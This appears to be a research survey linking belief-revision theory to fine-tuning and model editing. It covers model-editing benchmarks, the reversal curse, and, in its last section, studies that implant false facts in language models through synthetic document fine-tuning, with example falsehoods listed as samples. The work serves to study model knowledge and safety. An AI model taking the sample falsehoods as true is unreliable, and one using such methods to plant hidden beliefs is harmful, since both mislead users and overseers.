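The new information leaves two possibilities, that both countries are hot or that both are cold, and each overturns exactly one old belief. The person could choose either one, or more cautiously believe only that the climates match. Dalal's method gives the cautious result. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes this method as measuring how many basic facts differ between possibilities. Here both possibilities differ from the old beliefs by one fact, so the method keeps only what they have in common.

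*Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision* (Lindström and Rabinowicz, 1991) drops the assumption that there is always a single right revision and allows several equally reasonable ones. Someone testing a fine-tuned model would therefore accept a range of results. The model could reasonably come to believe that Urania is hot or that Saturnia is cold, but not both. A new belief that Saturnia is a monarchy is unsupported, because no reasonable revision includes it.

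### Why the smallest change can be the wrong one

AGM's guiding idea is minimal change, which means keeping as much of T as possible. Taken literally, this produces the kind of unsupported belief we want to rule out.

Go back to the swan, and suppose T leaves it open whether the Ondari River exists. Because T implies that the bird is white, it also implies both of these statements:

- The bird is white or the Ondari River exists.
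- The bird is white or the Ondari River does not exist.

Together the two statements imply that the bird is white, so we can't keep both. But a revision that keeps as much as possible must keep one of them. Once we add that the bird is not white, the statement we kept implies either that the river exists or that it doesn't, so seeing a dark swan has given us a firm opinion about a river. Gärdenfors reports the general theorem that when the new statement contradicts the old theory, a revision of this kind leaves us with an opinion on every statement in the language. Such a revision still satisfies all six basic postulates, so these postulates do not rule out unsupported changes when new content contradicts old beliefs.

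The opposite extreme is to take all the largest subsets of T that don't conflict with D and keep only what they have in common. This leaves only D and its consequences, so seeing the swan would wipe out all our other beliefs. This satisfies the postulates too. The solution in the 1985 paper lies between the two extremes. It keeps what the best of these subsets have in common.

Someone still has to choose the best subsets. Gärdenfors ranks beliefs by *entrenchment*, or how useful they are in planning and inquiry, and gives up the least entrenched first. For example, a law of nature usually outranks a single observation because it explains more. Aravanis calls such rankings extra-logical because the postulates only define the range of acceptable revisions.

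Another solution separates the beliefs someone holds independently from those that only follow from them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person who believes Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no separate reason to believe it. A person who gives up the first belief should therefore give up the second too. The two statements about the river also only follow from other beliefs, so they disappear along with the belief that the bird is white. On this approach, a belief is supported if it follows from D and the remaining independently held beliefs.

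How someone should revise their beliefs depends on more than what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. They then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her not to. Both conclusions are reasonable, even though their initial beliefs were logically equivalent.

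Two language models could differ in the same way. A tester who asked them only about the party and about Smith would get the same answers from both, and couldn't tell which change to expect in each after training. A hypothetical question asked before training, such as how Smith would vote if the party opposed the subsidy, might reveal the difference.

### Leaving unrelated subjects alone

Parikh had beliefs about where his children were, the state of his teeth and an election in India. Learning he was wrong about his children should not change what he believed about the election. He pointed out that the AGM postulates don't guarantee this, so he proposed an additional one.

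Suppose T can be split into two parts, A and B, that have no non-logical words in common, and the new statement D uses only words from A's vocabulary. Parikh's condition is that

T ∗ D = (A ∗ D) + B

In other words, the procedure should revise A and leave B as it was. Parikh proved that every theory in a finite propositional language has a unique finest split into unrelated parts, and that some revision procedure satisfies both his condition and the six postulates. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) extends the splitting theorem to infinite sets of statements. AGM revision can violate Parikh's condition, and the paper also shows how to modify it to prevent this.

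The condition prevents the theory from gaining beliefs about unrelated subjects as well as losing them. Since the revised part and B share no words, the new theory has exactly the same consequences about B's subjects as the old one. Learning about a swan can't add a belief about a river unless something in T connects them. This is a form of conservativity that covers only the unrelated vocabulary and also protects against forgetting.

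What counts as unrelated depends on what T contains. If someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, learning that Susan isn't beautiful should not affect the belief about Barbara. But it might if they also believe that Barbara made her money as Susan's modeling agent. A language model has many beliefs that link one subject to another: hotter ovens use more energy, energy costs money, and businesses can deduct costs from their taxes. Few subjects may be completely separate, in which case the condition protects very little.

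Which beliefs a new fact changes also depends on which statements we treat as basic. Parikh imagines that his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a film together and that neither is home yet. If the basic statements are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", his beliefs split into one part about each child. If he then learned that Uma was home, he would have to keep believing that Vikram was out. If the basic statements are instead "Uma is home" and "Vikram and Uma are either both home or both out", he would keep believing the second statement and conclude that Vikram was home too. That conclusion is more sensible, but logic doesn't require us to choose those basic statements.

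Fine-tuning is also a long series of small updates. The best-known postulates for repeated revision come from Darwiche and Pearl. One of them requires that if a later statement contradicts an earlier one, the resulting beliefs are the same as if the earlier one had never been received. Mary-Anne Williams and colleagues proved that these postulates are, in a strong sense, inconsistent with Parikh's condition, so we can't require a training run to satisfy them all.

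### The Bayesian version

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, whereas a language model assigns probabilities. For probabilities, the supported change is the one that Bayes' rule gives:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis h before the new information D. P(D | h) is the probability of D if h is true, and P(h | D) is the *posterior*, the probability of h once D is known.

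Suppose the prior gives a 90% chance that Saturnia is hot and a 70% chance that Urania is cold, and treats the two as independent. The chance that both are hot is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance that both are cold is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After we learn that the climates match, only these two possibilities remain, so the probability that both are hot is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. The probability that Urania is hot should therefore rise from 30% to 79%. If we swap the two levels of confidence, the same calculation gives only 21%, so the prior determines which of the two logically possible outcomes is more likely.

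The probability that Saturnia is a monarchy should not change if the prior treats that as independent of the climates. This is the probabilistic analogue of Parikh's condition, which applies to theories.

### Twelve problems with editing a model's beliefs

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to language models. *Model editing* means changing a model's answer about a particular fact, usually by adjusting its weights over a few training steps. The paper uses Bayesian reasoning as the gold standard and lists twelve open problems, most of which also arise for fine-tuning in general.

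The right conclusion to draw from new evidence depends on background beliefs. Suppose every raven seen so far is black and only one object in the world remains unobserved. If it turns out to be a green apple, we can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unobserved, we learn almost nothing from one green apple. So to decide whether a model has drawn a strange conclusion, we may need to know what else it believed.

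New information can also be consistent with many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The consequences of more extreme edits, such as the moon being made of cheese, are hard to imagine. For example, it's unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Even ordinary cases are hard to score. If a newly discovered species turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it's venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much.

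An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, so it may be unclear whether the lesson is that the claim is true or only that somebody wrote it. A sensible reader who learned only that somebody wrote it might doubt the writer.

The remaining problems concern the model, which may not have a single set of beliefs because it learned from many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts. There is also little reason to expect a few steps of next-token training to work like rational revision, since pretraining uses a fixed body of text and never requires a model to update its beliefs. However, Hase and colleagues mention some evidence that, during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

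### A test with exact answers

To measure the gap between editing and ideal revision, Hase and colleagues built a simplified setting in which they could calculate the right answer. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them as simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some facts made others more likely. For example, where people studied affected their probable occupation, and their birthplace affected their probable citizenship. The sentences were deliberately noisy. Of the ten sentences for each fact, at least six gave the most probable answer.

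They trained a language model with 83 million weights from scratch on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text, mainly by counting. It starts with a count of one for every possible answer, which is its prior, and adds one each time the answer appears. Suppose there were only three possible schools and the text placed Arthur Green at them six, three and one times. The counts would be seven, four and two, so the probabilities would be 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13. For his occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the schools:

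P(occupation) = ∑ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Hase and colleagues treated each edit as just enough extra observations to give the new answer a probability of at least 95%. In the three-school example, moving Green to the least likely school would take 207 extra observations. They edited the language model using rank-1 LoRA with 40 training steps, raising the probability of the new answer until every edit succeeded. They compared the two models on 5,000 test cases.

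The table covers the cases where an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question about the same subject. "Agreement" is how often the language model gave the Bayesian model's top answer. "Error" is the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

| Question about | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
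| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another kind of fact about another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 probably means that the correct answer changed while the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this inference. Across all the edits, including those that should have left the dependent answer unchanged, agreement on dependent facts fell from 0.93 to 0.76.

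This is mostly a failure to draw supported consequences. The results for other subjects show little sign of unsupported change, though an average can hide changes in individual answers if some improve and others worsen. The Bayesian comparison can detect both kinds of failure because it gives a target for every question, including those whose answers should stay the same.

The model was also inconsistent about the edited fact. It could complete a sentence with the new school, yet not rate the whole sentence as true. Over all edits, the average gap between the probability of the completion and the probability that the sentence was true grew from 0.40 to 0.52. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better, since theirs lacked some basic logical abilities. But *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found the same problem when it checked edited facts with true-or-false questions,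 and argues that apparent successes can rest on shortcuts instead of new knowledge.

The same kind of comparison is possible for a larger model if the task is narrow enough. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and are then shown which one the user preferred. The possible preferences about price, duration and so on form a fixed list, so the ideal recommendation can be calculated from a stated prior. A model with nine billion weights matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time after training on ideal recommendations, and 69% after training on users' true choices. After either kind of training, shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires.

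Training on correct answers therefore did not produce the most Bayesian model. But this experiment tests how a model updates on evidence within a conversation, not whether the fine-tuning itself changed the model's earlier beliefs according to Bayes' rule. That is harder to test because those beliefs had no stated prior.

### When nobody can write down the prior

For a general-purpose language model, the prior would have to cover everything the model believed before the training run and how those beliefs depend on each other, and nobody has such a list. We can get probabilities from the old model, but it can express them in two ways. It might assign an 80% probability to "Cowboy Carter" as the name of Beyoncé's latest album, or it might assign a 100% probability to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure". Hase and colleagues point out that we don't know which of these reflects the model's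 real confidence.

The answers may also fail to form a coherent prior. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, but in the small Wikidata model their sum was off by 0.22 on average, even before any editing. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and its negation a 50% chance. The prior for the claim could then be 70%, or 50% if taken from the negation. If new evidence is four times as likely when the claim is true, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 90% from the first prior and 80% from the second, and neither is a better candidate for the change the evidence supports.

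The Bayesian standard is exact once someone states a prior, but for most real models it doesn't pick out a single correct result. A tester could still use it by writing down several reasonable priors, working out the posterior for each, and counting a change as unsupported if it falls outside all the posteriors. The tester has to choose the priors before seeing the results, because almost any change is rational under some prior. For example, a prior that strongly linked baking temperatures to the existence of the Ondari River would make a new belief in the river rational.

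Under sensible priors, fine-tuning on facts about cakes should barely change the probability a model assigns to a claim about a river, so a large rise would be easy to classify as unintended. A change in the model's estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget is still hard to judge, because reasonable priors may allow anything from a small increase to a doubling.

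## Neural networks do not hold everything that follows from what they know

A set of statements is *closed* if it already contains every statement that follows from it. In symbols, B is closed when Cn(B) = B. Theories in logic are closed by definition, and AGM requires rational beliefs to be closed. Real believers' beliefs are not. The axioms of arithmetic imply infinitely many theorems, and someone who accepts the axioms has never thought of most of those theorems.

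We therefore have to separate what a language model believes explicitly from what those beliefs only imply. Let B be the model's beliefs by the working definition and Cn(B), as before, everything that follows from them. Models often fail to believe things that are only a step or two away from what they do believe. When this happens, B is not closed, and a tester cannot rely on asking the model to find out whether its beliefs imply something.

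### Short inferences that fail

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested models on sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". They checked whether a model accepted the third statement, counting only the sets where it accepted the first two. A model with false beliefs could therefore still get a perfect score by accepting what followed from them. They found no clear pattern among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Larger models were somewhat more coherent, but Claude Instant 1.2, an exception to this trend, was the most coherent.

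*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) lists typical failures from earlier research. A model may accept that anything made of metal conducts electricity and that a certain object does not, yet fail to conclude that the object isn't made of metal. It may also accept that nails are made of iron, that iron is a metal and that metals conduct electricity, but not accept that nails conduct electricity.

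Recent models can follow longer arguments, up to a point. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight frontier models on small programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from the facts and rules in the prompt. Although the programs had no negation or loops, accuracy fell towards chance once a proof needed more than ten steps. This was mainly because the models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, sometimes wrongly stating that a fact was missing.

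### The reversal curse

In the Prolog test, the prompt contained every premise. When a model has to reason from facts stored in its weights, it can fail even if the inference takes only one step.

Suppose we train a model on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". It learns to say what Barrington directed, but it may be unable to say who directed "A Journey through Time". Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this problem, the *reversal curse*, in which a model taught "A is B" may fail on "B is A". Barrington is a fictional person from their experiments.

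The training objective helps explain the failure. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Barrington's name comes before the film's title, so fine-tuning trains the model to predict the title from the name but not the name from the title.

Swapping the two names in a sentence does not always give a valid conclusion. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that each relation has its own inverse. "Ann is Ben's mother" implies that Ben is Ann's child, not that Ben is Ann's mother. A model that swapped the names in every sentence would pick up many unsupported beliefs.

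Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether models would learn from examples that relations work in both directions. They trained models on many facts both forwards and backwards and on other facts only forwards, then asked about the forward-only facts backwards. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0%. Models did better when training showed them a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. A four-billion-weight model trained this way scored 45% on fictional celebrities and 17% on comparisons between nonsense words. The score fell back to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the backward question asked for.

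Even the successful models seemed to have stored each fact twice, once in each direction. Their internal activity for a fact remained far from their activity for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a more complicated link might still exist. If the two directions are stored separately, further training could change one without changing the other.

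Larger models still have trouble with reversed questions, but often because they can't retrieve a fact they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article, and as *known* only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had encoded but did not know directly.

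For example, a model may be able to answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), but not which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but did equally well on both when they could pick the answer from a list. The information was in the weights, but the models' ability to retrieve it depended on the question.

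Whether a model can answer a reversed question can also depend on training sentences that contain no information. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-weight model on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The model almost never answered correctly when asked who Bob's wife was. After they added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, it answered up to 50% of the reversed questions correctly. For a simplified one-layer network, they proved that training on the original facts alone ranks the right name equal to the other candidates, and that adding the empty sentences ranks it higher.

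The two training sets are logically equivalent, so a rational believer would learn the same things from both, as AGM's Extensionality postulate requires. Fine-tuning violates this postulate. We can use logic to work out which conclusions the training data support, but not to predict which of them a model will draw.

### Answers that change with the context

A model's explicit beliefs may also depend on what else is in the prompt. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared 26 models' answers to questions with and without an irrelevant sentence in front. For instance, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Answers that shifted less were more likely to be right. On a set of arithmetic problems, ranking answers by how little they shifted placed a correct answer above a wrong one about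 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. On a statistics test, the only test that all 26 models took, newer models' answers tended to shift less.

Wu and colleagues suggest thinking of a model as a mixture of views, each with some probability, instead of a single coherent view. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how next-token training can produce such a mixture. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it in a different style. If a prompt's style makes it 80% likely that the first author wrote it, the best possible prediction gives the claim a probability of 80%. If the style makes the second author 80% likely, the claim gets 20%. More data or a larger model won't remove this difference, because both predictions match the training text.

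But the style of a question is usually not evidence about its answer. A model should give the same oven temperature whether it is asked in formal English or in slang. If the temperatures differ, there may be no single set B for a tester to write down.

### RippleEdits

When one fact changes, others have to change with it. If Rome were in France, the Colosseum would be in France too, and people in Rome might speak a different language. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the other facts that must change the *ripple effect* of an edit. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure how well edited models make these further changes.

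The benchmark has 4,000 edits based on Wikidata. Half are recent facts that a model may not have seen, and the rest are false facts, such as a new spouse for Bill Gates. For each of 54 relations, such as "sibling" or "capital", the researchers wrote logical rules by hand and used them to generate test questions within two steps of the edit. They tested only edits that had worked, and used only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The questions cover six criteria, which the table illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

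| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule are updated | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The new fact combines with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The new fact combines with facts that point to the edited subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
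| Subject aliasing | The edit applies under other names | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Independent facts about the subject remain | Prince's mother is unchanged |

In 2023, methods that edited the weights averaged only 38–66% across these criteria. Writing "Imagine that…" and the new fact in the prompt worked better, by an average of 29 points for a LLaMA model with seven billion weights. Facts about famous people and places were especially hard to update consistently, because famous subjects appear in more facts and so more has to change. One method, ROME, scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts in the model GPT-J, but 5.5% for facts about famous subjects.

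When models failed a question about a consequence of an edit, they often changed their answer to something the edit did not support. In a sample of 200 failures of ROME on GPT-2, the model gave the old answer in 27% of cases, something like "unknown" in 31%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the other 42%.

The benchmark tests only facts closely related to each edit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect whether editing the capital of France changed a model's answer about the population of Poland.

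Some of the expected answers are also debatable. If an edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, the two presumably share a mother, but she could be Prince's mother or Carminowe's. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case in which two people become siblings and either could take on the other's father, depending on whose family adopted whom. The edit doesn't specify which, so a tester should accept either result.

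### Perfect preservation without propagation

More recent editing methods are much better at leaving some facts unchanged. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts each weight change so that it barely affects the network's response to a sample of existing knowledge. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) compares AlphaEdit with the paper's own method, also called SUIT, and an older one, MEMIT, on 100 popular edits from RippleEdits. A score of 1 is perfect.

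| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

AlphaEdit preserved every fact in the preservation test, but the edited model got only 21% of the logical consequences right and failed every question of the second two-step kind. In the example, it would name Carminowe as Prince's sibling but leave him out when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records.

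Perfect preservation is easy to achieve if nothing else has to change. An unedited model would also score 1.000, because the benchmark includes only questions that it answered correctly before. So would a model with a note attached that gave the new answer to one question and did nothing else. By the working definition, a model that states a fact but does not use it in related tasks doesn't really believe it. If a tester finds no unsupported consequences in such a model, this may only be because the lesson had hardly any consequences.

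A model that fails to update related beliefs can also end up with contradictions. Suppose an edit changes Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, but the model still places him in the French league. If it also correctly places Inter Miami in Major League Soccer, its beliefs conflict. A tester who looked only for new beliefs would miss this, because the belief about the French league is old.

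AlphaEdit's preservation score of 1.000 covers only other correct answers to the edited question, such as Prince's other siblings. On other facts about the same subject, which should also have stayed the same, it scored 0.597. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on a broader set of neighbouring facts, using GPT-J, an old model with six billion weights. On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed did so, but 65% of those that should have stayed the same were wrong afterwards (71% for AlphaEdit).

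Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to teach a fact without most of its consequences. Dong and colleagues used LoRA to teach two small models one fact at a time. The models learned every fact but drew only 24% and 18% of the logical consequences. Dong and colleagues then derived related facts from rules such as "a person's mother is their father's spouse" and trained the models on those too. This raised the scores to 66% and 60%, though the models were now learning many of the consequences directly instead of inferring them. Synthetic document fine-tuning can implant a claim more deeply.

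### The old theory cannot be read off the answers

Under the standard from belief revision, a fine-tuned model is allowed to believe anything in Cn(B ∪ D), the set of everything that follows from the original model's beliefs B and the content of the training data D. To apply this standard, a tester needs to know what B implies, but the model's answers don't reliably show this. The original model may deny that blackbirds have wings even though its beliefs imply that they do.

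One solution is for the tester to write a fixed list of statements, record which ones the old model accepts, and use a theorem prover to work out what follows from them. After fine-tuning, any newly accepted statement on the list that does not follow from the recorded beliefs and D counts as unsupported.

The test misses unsupported beliefs about anything not on the list, and a gap in the list can make a reasonable belief look unsupported. For example, if the tester never asked whether a blackbird is a bird, the theorem prover cannot derive that blackbirds have wings. A model that works this out after fine-tuning then appears to have gained an unsupported belief.

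The recorded beliefs also have to be the model's own. If a model wrongly believes that a university is in Leeds, and then learns that someone studied at that university, it should conclude that the person studied in Leeds. The RippleEdits benchmark would mark that wrong, because its answers come from Wikidata. Dong and colleagues therefore made three new versions of the benchmark. One leaves out questions that depend on facts the model doesn't have, another rebuilds the questions from the model's own beliefs, and the third supplies the missing fact in the prompt.

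### Drawing out and adding

A fine-tuned model's new answer may follow from what the model already knew, even if it had never drawn that conclusion before. Suppose a model can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, but answers "Oasis" after fine-tuning on unrelated quiz questions. The training has *drawn out* a belief if the fact was already in the model's weights, but has *added* one if it wasn't, even though the answer is true.

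To tell the two apart, the tester has to try harder to get the answer from the old model. Using Calderon and colleagues' methods, the tester can give the old model the text that precedes the fact in a Wikipedia article, offer it a list of possible answers, or let it reason at length. If it reliably arrives at "Oasis" in any of these ways, fine-tuning probably did not add that answer. One correct choice from a list of four is weak evidence, because a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

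If the old model fails to derive a statement in all these attempts, that is only weak evidence that its beliefs don't imply it. The model may have the necessary facts but be unable to combine them, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. In the Prolog test, models often wrongly judged that a statement could not be proved.

The opposite mistake is to treat too many claims as drawn out of the model's original beliefs rather than added to them. If a model accepts the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem that follows from them is already in Cn(B). Fine-tuning that led the model to assert a deep theorem it could not prove would then have added nothing. That seems wrong, because the original beliefs gave the model no usable reason to assert the theorem. A tester could instead count a claim as implied only if the original model can derive it within a set amount of reasoning. But then whether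 a belief counts as new depends on the limit, and a model that reasons badly will appear to gain more from training than one that reasons well.

### When the old beliefs are inconsistent

Models also hold beliefs that contradict each other. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that accepted both that spiders give live birth and that they don't. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if B contains even one, every claim follows from B before any fine-tuning, and the standard can't distinguish between claims.

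Kassner and colleagues repaired such contradictions with a program outside the model. It prompts the model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then repeatedly for reasons behind those reasons, building a network of several hundred statements. A constraint solver then makes the network more consistent with the smallest total penalty, where overturning a belief carries a larger penalty if the model is more confident in it. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing the accuracy of the answers. But the model itself doesn't change, so a tester who used the repaired beliefs as the old theory would be comparing the fine-tuned model with the original model and solver together.

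Another repair is to use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In one common kind, a statement can be both true and false. In the swan example, suppose "the bird is white" is both, and "the Ondari River exists" is only false. Then "the bird is white or the Ondari River exists" and "the bird is not white" are both true, but it doesn't follow that the river exists.

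This logic also blocks some good reasoning. If a cake is in the oven or the fridge, and it isn't in the oven, we conclude that it's in the fridge. This inference has the same form as the argument about the river, so the logic blocks it too. A tester who relied on such a logic could classify a sensible conclusion as unsupported.

Graded confidence avoids the all-or-nothing problem. In the earlier example, a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. Dragonevskiy measures this kind of incoherence with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. A full bet pays $1 if its statement is true. A trader sells the model half a bet on the claim for 35 cents and half a bet on its negation for 25 cents. The trader collects 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whether or not the claim is true, making a profit of 10 cents. The nearest coherent probabilities are 60%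 and 40%, each 10 percentage points from the model's figure. The profit always equals this distance, so a small contradiction counts as a small error and doesn't make the standard empty.

Probabilities also show why a model need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose a coherent model is 99% sure of each of 11 premises, and a conclusion follows only from all of them together. The 1% doubts about each premise can add up to 11%, so the model may be only 89% sure of the conclusion. If a belief is anything above 95%, the model believes every premise but may reasonably not believe the conclusion. With 100 such premises, its confidence in the conclusion could be zero.

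This approach is hard to apply to large sets of probabilities, because checking whether they are coherent is *NP-complete*, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Checking small groups of related statements is feasible but can miss incoherence that appears only in larger groups.

Dragonevskiy found that a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked against models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, by comparing a model's answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same question in different formats. Training a model against a program that looks for such bets cut the profits from negation about a hundredfold. But this training is itself fine-tuning, so it changes the beliefs that a tester wants to measure. It can also remove contradictions without making the model's confidence any more reasonable. The model with 7 billion weights became almost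 perfectly coherent partly by becoming almost certain about most of the test statements.

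## What follows when a model is taught a new or false fact

The edited models in the RippleEdits tests learned a fact but few of its consequences. Models trained with synthetic document fine-tuning often do better, using the claim in tasks that never mention it. Testers then have many more downstream changes to classify as supported or unsupported.

### Three ways to teach 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods.

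- **Prompting** leaves the weights alone. Another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Direct weight editing** used AlphaEdit. The researchers broke their description of the false world into single sentences and edited each one.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. A model listed types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), thought up specific documents of each type, wrote them, and then criticised and revised them. This cost about $80 per fact.

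The facts came in four grades of plausibility. The last column describes the models trained on synthetic documents.

| Grade | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Belief survives challenge, and even the strictest internal test cannot tell it from knowledge |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Belief survives challenge, and three of five facts pass the strictest internal test |
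| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Belief mostly survives challenge, but fails the strictest internal test |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Belief is often fragile, and fails the strictest internal test |

Prompted models and models trained on documents used most of the false facts in practical tasks and indirect questions, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. AlphaEdit links a subject to a new object, which suits a change such as moving France's capital to Rome. It works poorly for a story about a state referendum. The sentence "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too short to identify the amendment, and a longer sentence makes the link between subject and object less clear.

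Only false beliefs taught through document training held up well when challenged. The trained models kept most of these beliefs when a second model argued against them, and also held them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though every document was in English. Letting a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model think for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

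A harder test shows the model full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asks which is real. Belief in the egregious falsehoods held up poorly on this test, whether researchers had instilled it with prompts or documents. Belief also fell a lot when a fake web search returned the true description. But that drop is weak evidence against the belief, because a fake search supporting the falsehood swayed the original model about as much in the other direction.

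For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on statements about unrelated subjects to tell true from false using the model's internal activity. The classifier usually rated the taught false claim as true and the claim it replaced as false, except for the most egregious facts. Prompting had the same effect, so this test can't show whether the model will keep a belief when someone argues against it.

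The strictest test taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true facts, and also included 20 facts the model had not been taught. The researchers trained a classifier on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, so it had to find a sign of falsehood that carried over to a new fact. The classifier responded partly to a feature that is active on "what if" scenarios, such as a snail crawling round the moon.

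How well a model will learn a false fact is partly predictable. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts.

### Training on documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models' belief stayed about the same, although a careful reader would consider the source.

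They also put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were untrue. The model identified such documents as false when asked directly, but training on them weakened belief only in the egregious facts and had little or no effect on belief in the rest.

These training documents state that the claim is false. If a model trained on them comes to believe the claim, that belief is an unsupported change, because it does not follow from the model's old knowledge and the documents together. A tester who looks only for side effects would miss this change, because it is belief in the taught claim itself.

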